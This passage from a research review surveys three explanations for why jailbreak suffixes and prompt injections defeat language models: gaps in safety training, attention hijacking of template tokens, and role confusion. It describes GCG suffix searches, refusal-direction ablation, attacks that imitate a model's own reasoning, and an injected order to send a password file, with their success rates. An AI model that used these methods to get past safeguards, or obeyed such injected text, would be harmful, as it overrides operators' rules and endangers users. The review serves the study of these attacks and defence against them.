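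Cherepanova and Zou also examined the model's internal representation of the last token in each prompt. On a two-dimensional map of these representations for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the optimised prompts clustered apart from both readable prompts and random tokens. Prompts from the older AutoPrompt search fell in the same cluster. The optimised prompts were about as improbable as random tokens, so improbability alone can't explain the separation. In the Vicuna models, the optimised prompts lay between the readable prompts and the random tokens. The clusters are consistent with the idea that safety training missed a region, but the map can't show what training did there.

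Other results count against a simple version of this view. Models usually respond to random tokens with a reply that the question makes no sense, so unfamiliar text alone is not enough to control them. Removing or replacing one token also broke over 70% of the optimised prompts, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. Even if safety training gave no protection against gibberish, an attacker would still need to find the rare strings that lead to a particular reply.

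A later test supports part of the finding. In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) looked for gibberish that would draw harmful replies from four open models (Llama-2, Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral), each with about 7 billion weights. Their gradient-free search moved through a 100-token string one position at a time, tried five random replacements at each position and kept the best one if it improved the score, up to a limit of 100,000 evaluations. Another model then judged whether the replies were harmful and on topic.

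The search had a high success rate, but it needed much longer strings and more queries than ordinary suffix attacks. Rando and Vaiter conclude that a readable request makes an attacker's search easier. All 50 of their targets were harmful, so they did not repeat the comparison with harmless text. The evidence for that comparison still comes from Cherepanova and Zou's four models from 2023.

### Gibberish that keeps its meaning

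Mismatched generalisation requires the model to understand the text that its safety training missed. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao et al., 2025) shows that models can understand garbled text. The researchers used a search like GCG to scramble sentences into strings that two small models could still translate back, then asked other models plain questions about the contents. The sentences described invented things, so the models couldn't answer from memory. GPT-4o answered 88% of the questions correctly from the scrambled text and 98% from the originals. It scored 61% when the researchers shuffled the words and inserted symbols without using the search.

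The ability to read scrambled text seems to come from pretraining. A version of Llama-3-8B with no chat training solved 42% of a set of scrambled maths problems after seeing eight examples, compared with 87% of the originals. This fits Wei and colleagues' account well, but it also raises the question of why a model's refusal training doesn't apply to a garbled request if the model can recover its meaning.

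One answer is that later training ties refusal more to the usual wording of harmful requests than to their meaning. Another experiment by Duan and colleagues suggests that training can carry over in the other direction, from unfamiliar text to ordinary text. Models trained on 1,000 scrambled instructions with readable answers did about as well on ordinary instructions as models trained on unscrambled ones. The models may have learned much of this from the readable answers, though. On one commonsense test, Llama-3-8B scored 57.9% after training on scrambled instructions and 60.4% after training with the instructions left blank.

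### The comparison with adversarial images

Researchers had already spent a decade studying similar failures in image classifiers, where tiny changes to a picture can make the classifier assign it any label an attacker chooses. Carlini and colleagues extended this work to open chatbots that accept pictures. They found that altered images easily made these models produce toxic text, and partly for that reason they expected better text attacks to follow.

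Images were easier to attack because a pixel, unlike a token, can change by a tiny amount. Such small changes can also leave a photograph looking the same to people, whereas a GCG suffix is plainly visible. A customer attacking the shop's agent doesn't need to hide the suffix, but a courier who puts one in a delivery note risks someone noticing it.

The analogy therefore gives the first view only limited support. Adversarial images show that a neural network can fail on an input almost identical to a familiar one. Wei and colleagues also point out that adversarial images usually cause mistakes, whereas jailbreaks bring out abilities that the model has but was trained not to use.

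### What the view predicts

If these strings work because they are unfamiliar, software should be able to detect them before the model replies. The obvious measure is perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the text. By Cherepanova and Zou's figures, the typical token in an optimised prompt was roughly 2,000 times less probable than one in a readable prompt. A filter could easily detect a difference that large, but it would miss an attack written in fluent prose.

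Safety training on a wider range of text should also help. Wei and colleagues argue that safety training has to cover the same range of text as the model's abilities. Making models larger won't achieve this, and could widen the gap if a larger model learns to read more kinds of text that safety training doesn't include. Adversarial training, in which developers add attacks to the training text, directly tests whether wider training helps.

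Readable attacks are harder to explain with this view. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) combined familiar jailbreak techniques in plain language against an open OpenAI model and raised the success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%. They attribute the increase to safety training that had covered the techniques only separately. They may be right, but almost any successful attack differs from the training examples in some way. If researchers identify the gap only after an attack succeeds, they can use the view to explain any result but not to predict one. To test it properly, they would have to specify in advance what the training covered, and developers rarely publish the data needed to do that.

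## Second view: inserted tokens take over the computation that decides the reply

While the first view explains adversarial strings by what training left out, the second explains them by what happens inside the model as it reads the prompt. The template tokens after the user's message are the same in every conversation, and the model computes the first word of its reply from the list of numbers at the last of these tokens. According to this view, a suffix works because it supplies most of the information that attention carries to the template tokens, leaving little from the harmful request.

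Other studies provide independent evidence that these tokens matter. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety decisions of various chat models rely too much on information gathered in the template. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the template tokens because removing those that follow the request made models refuse significantly fewer harmful requests, according to their post on the work.

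### Splitting attention into shares

A layer's attention step adds up contributions from all the tokens so far, so researchers can calculate how much came from each. They call each of the parallel comparisons in a layer an attention head. Head h gives token i a weight Aₕ(i), multiplies that token's list of numbers xᵢ by a matrix Wₕ learned in training, and passes on the result in proportion to the weight. Leaving out some rescaling, the total that reaches the last template token is

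Y = Σᵢ Σₕ Aₕ(i) xᵢWₕ.

Because this is a sum, it splits exactly into a part from the request, a part from the suffix and a part from everything else. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used this to define a dominance score. If Y_T is the part that comes from a span of tokens T, the span's score is

D(T) = (Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖².

The dot product is large when the span's contribution is large and points the same way as the total. Dividing by the squared length of the total makes all the spans' scores add up to one. Attention weights alone would be a poorer measure, because a head can give a token a large weight and still pass on very small numbers.

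Suppose that each contribution consists of only two numbers. A user first adds some filler to a harmful request, then replaces the filler with an optimised suffix:

| Span | Contribution with filler | Score | Contribution with suffix | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | (4, 2) | 0.88 | (1, 0.5) | −0.04 |
| Added text | (0, 0.5) | 0.06 | (−4, 3) | 0.96 |
| Everything else | (0, 0.5) | 0.06 | (0, 0.5) | 0.08 |
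| Total | (4, 3) | 1.00 | (−3, 4) | 1.00 |

With filler, the squared length of the total is 4² + 3² = 25. The request's dot product with the total is 4 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 22, so its score is 22/25, or 0.88. With the suffix, the request contributes a quarter of what it did before, and its contribution points slightly against the new total, so its score is negative. The score measures where the total came from, not whether the total makes the model more likely to refuse.

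### Cutting the connection and restoring it

Ben-Tov and colleagues worked mainly with a small Google model, Gemma2-2B. They collected 1,200 suffixes, including some from intermediate steps, by running GCG searches on 300 different requests. They then paired each suffix with each of 741 harmful requests, making nearly 900,000 prompts, and had another model grade the replies. They defined a suffix's universality as its success rate across all 741 requests. The strongest suffixes succeeded on 20% to 60% of them.

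They then took 1,000 successful attempts and applied attention knockout, which sets the attention weights between two chosen spans to zero in every layer. When they cut the connection from the suffix to the final template tokens, the model consistently refused. Cutting the connection from the suffix to the opening words of the reply only occasionally caused a refusal. The suffix therefore has most of its effect before the model writes anything.

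The suffix does more than make the model open its reply with compliant words such as "Sure". Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the knockout while forcing the reply to begin with blank spaces, random punctuation or "Sure", and the attacks still failed nearly every time. When they supplied an entire compliant opening, the knockout still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. The attacks that survived suggest that the opening also helps the attacks succeed.

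Knockout shows that the attack needs this connection. To test whether the information at the template tokens is also enough for the attack to succeed, the researchers used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They made 300 pairs of attempts, each with one failure and one success on the same request. In the failed run, they replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens with those from the successful run. The prompt still contained the failed suffix, but in most cases the model gave the harmful answer. Extending the patch a few tokens into the reply raised the success rate slightly.

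Both runs in a pair had the same request, so a difference between requests can't explain the result. But the copied numbers included contributions from the request and the rest of the prompt as well as the suffix. The patching experiment is therefore strong evidence about where the model determines its reply, and weaker evidence that the suffix's own contribution is what matters there.

### How optimised suffixes differ from other text

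A high dominance score would mean little if all text at the end of a request had one, so Ben-Tov and colleagues compared 100 GCG suffixes with five other kinds of text of similar length (about 20 tokens) on 30 harmful requests. These were random words or characters, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, forceful demands that the reply begin with a greeting, and handwritten jailbreaks that demand a compliant opening. Over the upper half of the model's layers, the GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the other texts, and the request's score was much lower.

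The random words and irrelevant facts show that adding 20 tokens isn't enough to produce the same effect. The demands for a greeting show that a commanding tone isn't the full explanation. The handwritten jailbreaks were written to get the same compliant opening that GCG optimises for, so the attacker's aim doesn't explain the difference either. GCG suffixes also stood out when the researchers added them to harmless requests.

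Dominance scores varied a lot among the GCG suffixes. For 350 suffixes, the researchers averaged each one's score over 30 requests and compared it with the suffix's universality, measured as its success rate across the full set. In the later-middle layers, more universal suffixes tended to have higher scores. The rank correlation was highest at layer 20, where it was 0.55 (1 would mean identical rankings). On a small Qwen model it reached 0.62.

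This correlation could have arisen because a model that is about to comply processes the whole prompt differently. To rule that out, Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attempts the model had refused, and the trend persisted. The correlation is moderate (0.55), so other differences between suffixes must also affect how widely they work.

The researchers also strengthened and weakened the connection and measured the effect on success. When they rewarded attention from the template tokens to the suffix during GCG's search, the average universality of the resulting suffixes rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2, with smaller gains on a Llama and a Qwen model. To weaken the connection, they ranked the contributions from the user's tokens to the final template tokens by attention weight and shrank the top 1% to a tenth of their size. The method doesn't require knowing which tokens belong to a suffix,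 so it can run on every prompt.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% |

The starting rates are equal because the researchers built each test set so that three in five attempts would succeed. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about two percentage points. The experiment is the best evidence that dominance contributes to the attack's success, because removing a mere side effect would not stop the attack. It is weaker evidence that the change would work as a defence, because the suffixes came from searches on the unprotected models, and an attacker who knew about the change could search for strings that work despite it.

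### The refusal direction

Dominance measures how much of the information at the last template token came from the suffix, but not how that information affects the reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a way to measure its effect on refusal. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, recorded the list of numbers at the template tokens after each request, and subtracted one average from the other:

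r = average(harmful) − average(harmless).

The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible lists. A model's list x lies further along it when x · r is larger. The researchers calculated r for many combinations of layer and token position, and kept the direction that best controlled refusal.

They did this for 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. When they removed the component along r at every layer and position, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests, while their scores on most tests of general ability barely changed. When they added r instead, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These experiments show that the direction affects refusal and isn't just correlated with it. Arditi and colleagues caution that "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, and that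 r might represent something else, such as danger.

Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. At the last token of a request, a model's activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, while at the last template token they cluster by whether the model will refuse. To test the difference, the researchers added a question to harmless requests that asked whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

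Some jailbreaks greatly reduced the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. This fits the second view well. The model represents the request as harmful while processing it, but that information then has too little effect at the template tokens. The difference between the two signals may also explain a conflict that Arditi and colleagues mention. They found that suffixes caused a large change in the refusal direction, whereas earlier research had found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

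### Which suffixes work on other requests

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues used the refusal direction to study why some suffixes transfer between requests and others don't. For each of four models (Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B), they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not optimised for.

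Let a be the model's list of numbers at the end of a request without a suffix, and b the list with one. The researchers calculated three measures:

- Refusal connectivity, a · r, is how far the request alone lies along the refusal direction.
- Suffix push, a · r − b · r, is how far the suffix moves the model back along that direction.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of b − a that is at right angles to r, so it captures changes unrelated to the refusal direction.

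A statistical model then estimated how each measure affected the odds of success when it considered all three together:

| Measure | Qwen2.5 | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Each number is the change in the log odds of success when a measure rises by one standard deviation, so a positive number means that success becomes more likely. For suffix push, such a rise multiplies the odds of success by about 3 on Llama-3.2 and about 37 on Llama-2. Suffix push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where the request's refusal connectivity had a larger effect. The effect of the orthogonal shift was small and differed in sign between models. Together, the measures explained between 19% and 69% of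 the variation in success.

The similarity of two requests explained less than 5% on every model. A suffix optimised for one request is therefore only slightly more likely to work on a similar request than on a very different one. If suffixes exploited the wording or topic of particular requests, similarity should have mattered more.

The strong result for suffix push calls for some caution because the researchers measured it after adding the suffix, when the model may already be close to refusing or complying. Almost anything that made the model comply would lower the refusal signal at that point. Interventions give better evidence of causation, and they show a weaker effect. When Ball and colleagues rewarded suffix push during GCG's search on Llama-3.2, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 attempts (1.4% to 2.1%). Stronger rewards reduced the number of successes again.

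*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) used no target opening and chose suffixes only by how far they moved a model away from refusal. On 22 harmful requests, these suffixes produced more jailbreaks than no suffix, but the effect was much weaker than when the same method steered models towards German. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, had more success when their search suppressed the refusal direction at all layers and positions than when it targeted one layer and position. A measurement at one layer and one token probably misses part of what a good suffix does.

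### How the two accounts fit together

Dominance and suffix push may be two measurements of the same process. In the invented example above, suppose the first number is the amount of refusal. Replacing the filler with the suffix lowers it from 4 to −3, a push of 7. Of this, 3 comes from the request's contribution falling from 4 to 1, and the other 4 comes from the suffix's own contribution. The second number changes by 1, which is the orthogonal shift.

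Arditi and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this push in a small Qwen model. They added one GCG suffix to 128 harmful requests and compared it with random suffixes of the same length. The random suffixes left the refusal signal high, while the GCG suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. The GCG suffix also made the eight attention heads that normally contributed most to refusal move their attention from the request to the suffix, and their contribution to refusal fell sharply. This is the same shift that the dominance score measures, although the evidence comes from a single suffix on a single model.

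Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found evidence that attack text can reduce refusal directly, as well as by drawing attention away from the request. They studied several kinds of successful attacks, including GCG, on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In each model, about 20 attention heads responded to harmful requests but were suppressed during attacks. Most of these heads were in the first few layers. When the researchers traced the suppression back to individual tokens, they found that the attack's own tokens pushed these heads away from refusal.

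To test causation, they artificially suppressed the heads on requests that the models normally refused. With eight heads suppressed, Llama-3 complied 95% of the time and Llama-2 82% of the time. Suppressing about 20 random heads produced compliance rates of only 4% and 10%, respectively. Other heads, in the middle layers, still responded to the harmful content even when an attack succeeded, so the attack had overridden the model's recognition of harm without erasing it.

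The second view is also compatible with the first, because gaps in training could explain why a suffix affects these heads so strongly. *From Stories to Features* (2026) offers a small clue. It compared models' internal features at the last special token, with and without GCG suffixes, and found that the suffixes had shifted safety-related features before the reply began. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was in a feature associated with fulfilling encoded requests. The model may have been processing the suffix somewhat like a cipher, the kind of text that Wei and colleagues argued safety training had missed.

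Jailbreaks that don't use optimised suffixes may work differently. *HARC* (2026) compared three of them. DAN, a role-play prompt, suppressed the model's refusal signal but not its harmfulness signal. PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, did the reverse. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as computer code, suppressed both. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single method may also work differently on different requests. For each prompt, it looked for the smallest set of internal changes that would restore refusal, and needed six changes on average for a Llama chat model.

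### Strings placed before the request

The most direct challenge to the second view comes from moving the string. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG on five open models with the optimised tokens placed either before or after the request. Neither position was consistently better:

| Model | String before the request | String after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
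| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

When the string came after the request, the later layers attended more to the string than to the request, in line with earlier research. When the string came first, most layers attended more to the request, but the attacks still succeeded. This suggests that a string can work without capturing the model's attention.

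The findings conflict partly because they rest on different measurements. Eddoubi and colleagues averaged the attention weights from the words of the reply, whereas the dominance score measures what reaches the template tokens before the reply. The knockout experiment showed that a suffix's direct connection to the reply matters much less than its connection to those template tokens. Raw attention weights also leave out the size and direction of what each token contributes.

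Token order is another possible answer. A token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so a string placed before the request can change how the model represents the request, but a suffix can't. When the string comes first, the template tokens might give most of their attention to the request but receive information that the string has already altered. The dominance score would count that information as coming from the request. Eddoubi and colleagues found that earlier layers gave more attention to strings placed first, and the heads that Yin and colleagues found suppressed during attacks were also mostly in early layers.

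None of these studies cut the connections from a string placed before the request, so this answer remains a hypothesis. The evidence so far supports the claim that GCG suffixes dominate the final template tokens, but it doesn't show that every adversarial string must do so.

In the shop's case, the courier's note comes just before the final reply, much like a suffix. The customer's message comes just before the agent's output only when the agent chooses its first tool call.

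### From refusals to an operator's rules

Almost all the suffix experiments used open models with 1 to 13 billion weights. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion weights, but they analysed a suffix only on their smallest model. Cakar and colleagues found that larger models resisted their attacks while smaller ones were vulnerable. The larger models may be harder to take over this way, or the search may have needed more computing power than the researchers had.

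Like the original GCG tests, these experiments tested trained refusals rather than an operator's rule, and there is little reason to think the shop's ban on refunds works through the refusal direction. One result from Arditi and colleagues suggests that written instructions can work without it. They edited the weights of Llama-2-7B so that it could no longer represent the refusal direction. The edited model complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without its default system instructions, which contain explicit safety guidelines, but only 22.6% with them. An edited Qwen model of the same size, whose default instructions were minimal, complied about as often with them as without. However, further tests suggested that the wording of the instructions alone didn't explain the difference between the models.

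The two accounts imply different outcomes for the shop. If a suffix works only by reducing the refusal signal, the rule against refunds could keep much of its force, but if it crowds out all other input to the template tokens, the rule should lose influence along with the request. Ben-Tov and colleagues found signs that GCG suffixes also suppress the contribution of the tokens before the user's message, but in their prompts those tokens were only template markers and included no operator's rule. Studies of attention during prompt injection test this more directly, because their prompts contain a rule to break.

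## Third view: the model misjudges who is speaking

The shop's refund rule depends on who is asking, so the agent can apply it only if the model can tell the shop's words from a stranger's. According to the third view, the model often can't, because it judges who is speaking mostly by how the text sounds. If a courier's note reads like an instruction from the shop's manager, the model gives it the manager's authority. This explanation was developed to account for prompt injection, while the other two grew out of research on jailbreaks.

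### Moving an instruction between roles

If labels decided how much authority text has, an instruction should carry more weight in the system message than in the user's. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested this on six models from 2024 with pairs of contradictory rules. For example, the system message asked for at least ten sentences, and the user's message asked for fewer than five. With only one rule to follow, the models obeyed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the rules clashed, they followed the system's rule in only 9.6% to 45.8% of replies, depending on the model. Some of the remaining replies followed neither rule.

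The researchers also added a sentence stating which rule should win, and placed it in either the system message or the user message. In some trials they labelled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" as well. The table shows how often each model followed the rule that was supposed to win:

| Model | Sentence in system message | Sentence in user message | System message, rules labelled | User message, rules labelled |
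|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.9% | 19.1% | 38.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 21.5% | 37.2% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 37.4% | 75.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.3% | 45.0% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.2% | 40.2% | 70.5% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% | 75.1% |

Without the labelled rules, moving the sentence changed the result by less than five points in five of the six models. The change was larger in GPT-4o, but the sentence worked better in the user message, which is supposed to have less authority. Labelling the rules in plain words helped far more than the choice of role. The tests used formatting rules and older models, so the figures don't show how well a current model would follow a ban on refunds.

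Behaviour alone also can't show why the role mattered so little. A model might identify the source of an instruction correctly and then ignore the ranking, or it might get the source wrong. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell which happened.

### How a role probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. Ye and colleagues built probes for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning, which many recent models write under a separate label before they reply.

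Ordinary conversations would make poor training data for such a probe. User messages usually look like questions and reasoning looks like notes, so a probe could score well by recognising style alone. The researchers took 250 passages of web text unrelated to chat and put each one under all five labels. Because the wording was the same under every label, the probe could learn only how the label changed the model's activations on the words that followed. They left out the activations at the label's own tokens and added filler text so that the probe couldn't infer the label from position.

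For a token with activations h, the probe calculates

P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σₖ exp(w_k · h + b_k),

where training sets the weights w and b for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. The probabilities add up to one. A token with a user score of 80% has activations much like those that a genuine user label produces.

### One conversation under three sets of labels

Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. They ran it with the correct labels, with no labels, and with the entire conversation inside a single user label. The table shows the average score for the role that each kind of text originally had:

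| Kind of text | Correct labels | No labels | All labelled as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Model's replies | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |

When everything was labelled as user text, the reasoning had an average user score of only 2%, although the label should have made it high. The probe had learned to detect the effect of labels, yet it gave nearly the same result when the label was missing or wrong. The researchers conclude that style and labels affect overlapping features inside the model, and that style has the stronger effect when they conflict.

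The pattern also held in a larger test closer to the courier's note. The researchers put 200 conversations inside a tool label and tested them on four open models with 20 to 120 billion weights. The users' messages still had average user scores of 76% to 88%, and their tool scores never exceeded 20%. The label lowered the user score in gpt-oss-20b from 99.7% to 87.6%, but the score would have fallen close to zero if the label alone had determined it.

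### Text that imitates a trusted role

To test whether this misjudgement affects what models do, Ye and colleagues added text imitating a trusted role, the model's own reasoning, to 313 harmful requests. Six OpenAI models almost never complied with the requests alone, but with the imitation they complied about 60% of the time on average. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), which suggests that the models didn't evaluate the argument as they would one from an untrusted source.

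The researchers then had another model rewrite each imitation in ordinary prose while keeping the same argument. Success fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the average reasoning score of the inserted text fell from 79% to 29%. The model's genuine reasoning scored 68%, lower than the original imitations. Replacing just one characteristic two-word phrase cut success to 42%, and changing only the sentence structure cut it to 26%.

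A separate test used an ordinary injected command that did not imitate reasoning. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained an order to send a file of passwords to an outside server. The researchers surrounded the same order with 212 different framings. Some stated in plain words who had written it, some imitated chat formatting, and some were irrelevant filler. Before the agent responded, the probe measured the user score of only the order, not the framing around it.

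Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. Framings that attributed the order to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. An attacker could therefore change how the model represented the order just by claiming that someone else had written it. The score also predicted success among framings that claimed the same role. In the researchers' statistical model, the coefficient on the user score was 6.01, so each 10-percentage-point increase in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

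### Is the misjudgement the cause?

The probe's score might be predictive without being causal, just as a thermometer reading can predict who is ill without causing the illness. Owain Mogford, who attacks AI systems professionally to find their weaknesses, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b and got results in the same direction. He then used 16 harmful requests and tried to change the model's judgement of role directly, without changing the text.

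Pushing the activations along the probe's reasoning direction barely affected how often attacks succeeded. Pushing them along a direction designed to change compliance also had little effect, so the method may have been too weak. Replacing the activations of the imitation with those of the plain rewrite cut success from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much. Mogford considered both tests inconclusive but found two reasons for doubt. About 95% of the difference between the two versions' activations lay outside the directions the probe uses, and the score no longer predicted success when he compared only texts in the same style.

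Charles Ye, posting as charlescye, replied that the probe's directions are downstream measurements and that the paper doesn't claim they are the cause. He conceded that rewriting the style changes many things at once. He considers the test with the 212 framings cleaner because the order stays fixed and the score comes before the response. He argues that anything else that explained the link would have to vary with real labels, respond to false claims about the author and influence compliance, which would make it the role itself or part of it.

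This argument still assumes that a framing affects compliance only through the model's judgement of the source. A framing might also raise the success rate by making the order stand out from the rest of the page. The test is good evidence that the framing matters and that the user score tracks its effect, but it doesn't fully isolate the cause.

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so. They gave models the same command either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise, and varied whether it was in quotation marks. They found a direction by taking the difference between the average activations in the two cases, much as Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, reducing excess activation along this direction cut the success rate of attacks from 46% to 26% without hurting performance on ordinary tasks.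 In a test with six tools, it cut the use of values supplied by the attacker from 88.2% to 12.4%. The effect on a smaller Qwen model was too small to distinguish from chance.

These results support half of the third view, that treating text as an instruction makes the model more likely to act on it. They don't test the other half, because the sentence around the command, rather than the command's style or role label, determined whether it counted as an instruction.

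Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared ways of detecting injections on two newer open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. One was an adapted role probe, which measured how much the injected text resembled system text. Given one successful attack and one harmless text, the probe gave the attack the higher score 82% of the time on Qwen and 80% on Gemma. For failed attacks, the figures were 63% and 76%. A measure of how far attention had moved away from the trusted instruction did better on successful attacks, at 95% and 89%. This result favours the second view as an explanation of what happens just before the reply, although misjudging the source could be one reason attention moves.

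### What labels still do

Ye and colleagues claim that the boundary between roles doesn't exist in the model's internal representations. Their own probes are evidence against a literal reading of this claim, because a probe can learn to recognise role labels on neutral text only if the labels affect those representations.

Other researchers have found that the trace can matter a great deal. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put identical text in an assistant, user or system message, changing only the label. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for the assistant message clearly differed from those for the other two. Seven of the 13 could also identify their own messages when asked, including gpt-oss-20b, the model used in most of the role-confusion experiments.

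The researchers then edited a few directions in the models' activations. In every model they edited, this could stop the model from recognising its own message or make it more likely to claim a user's message as its own. The edits also changed how some models played a guessing game in which the right move depended on who had written a message, even though the models were not asked who wrote it.

The two sets of results are compatible because Li and colleagues kept the text the same, so style never conflicted with the label. A model can use the label when nothing contradicts it and still be misled by text that imitates someone else. The 12 models that didn't mark their own messages also show that the effect of labels varies widely.

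For system instructions, position seems to be a stronger cue than the label. Ye and colleagues removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly labelled system message 100 tokens from the start. In gpt-oss-20b, that message had a system score of about 5%, while unlabelled text at the beginning scored close to 100%. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes a similar shortcut in models given extra training to separate roles. When general remarks came before the key instruction in the system message, the models no longer distinguished the roles properly.

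This cue should help the shop, because its rules come first and neither the customer nor the courier can put anything ahead of them. It may help less with a rule near the end of a long set of instructions. The probes also had some success predicting these failures. On 160 prompts with conflicting instructions, adapted from Geng and colleagues, the balance between system and user scores was a better predictor than the number of tokens of whether the model would follow the user's instruction.

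### Does this explain gibberish?

A GCG suffix doesn't sound like a user, an operator or a model's reasoning, at least to a human reader. Nobody appears to have published a test of role probes on optimised strings like this. Ye and colleagues tested imitations and ordinary injections, and left open whether other kinds of attack work the same way.

Gibberish may contain role cues that people don't notice. In gpt-oss-20b, one common word strongly raised the reasoning score when its token had no leading space, but the usual token with a space did not. A search that tries thousands of tokens could easily find cues like this. Geiping and colleagues found a piece of Llama-2's role markers among the tokens that recurred in their optimised attacks. This fits the idea, but they didn't measure whether that piece changed the role the model assigned to the text.

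This view also has trouble explaining ordinary jailbreaks. The harmful request is already in the user's message, and the model refuses it even when it identifies the user correctly, so making the suffix sound more like a user wouldn't help. The suffix would have to resemble something with more authority, such as system text or the model's own reasoning, or work in some other way.

Researchers could test this by running role probes on the 1,200 suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues collected, which vary greatly in strength. If the third view applies to gibberish suffixes, the stronger ones should score higher for a trusted role. If they don't, role confusion would explain some attacks but not these. The probe's score is available before the model replies, so researchers would be testing a prediction made in advance, which the first view rarely allows.

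### What the view predicts

If authority depends on how text sounds, an attacker doesn't need strange tokens. Fluent text that imitates the right role should work at least as well as gibberish, and it should work on models that the attacker can't search. The attack by Ye and colleagues, which imitated reasoning, fits this because it used neither the models' weights nor repeated attempts. Its 60% result isn't directly comparable with GCG's results, though, because the models and requests were different.

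If this view is right, teaching a model to recognise known attacks will also help only until attackers change the wording. Ye and colleagues expected developers to train models to spot their imitation without correcting the misjudgement that lets it work. charlescye later suggested that heavy training against attacks makes models rely less on their own reasoning, which would block the imitation but might also make the written reasoning a poorer guide to what the model does. A lasting remedy would need training or a design that makes the model give the label more weight than the style when it judges who is speaking.

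Filtering out improbable text wouldn't be enough either, because a well-written courier's note that sounds like the shop's manager would probably pass a perplexity filter.

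## Does it matter that the text is unnatural?

According to the first view, adversarial strings work because they are strange, but on the other two, their strangeness could be a by-product of the search. GCG's score ignores readability, and nearly all the strings it can choose from are unreadable, so it would usually produce gibberish even if readable strings worked just as well.

### How a filter measures strangeness

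The usual measure is perplexity. If a language model gives a token the probability p, its surprise at that token is −log p, in units called nats. Perplexity averages the surprise over all n tokens and converts it back from a logarithm:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 20 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity measures only one sense of "out-of-distribution", how improbable the sequence is, and can't show whether safety training covered the text.

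Suppose a customer sends the shop's agent 80 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each, followed by 20 gibberish tokens at 9 nats each. The average is (80 × 3 + 20 × 9)/100 = 4.2 nats per token. In the last row of the table, the same gibberish follows a much shorter message.

| Text scored | Average surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary tokens | 3.0 nats | 20 |
| 20 gibberish tokens | 9.0 nats | 8,100 |
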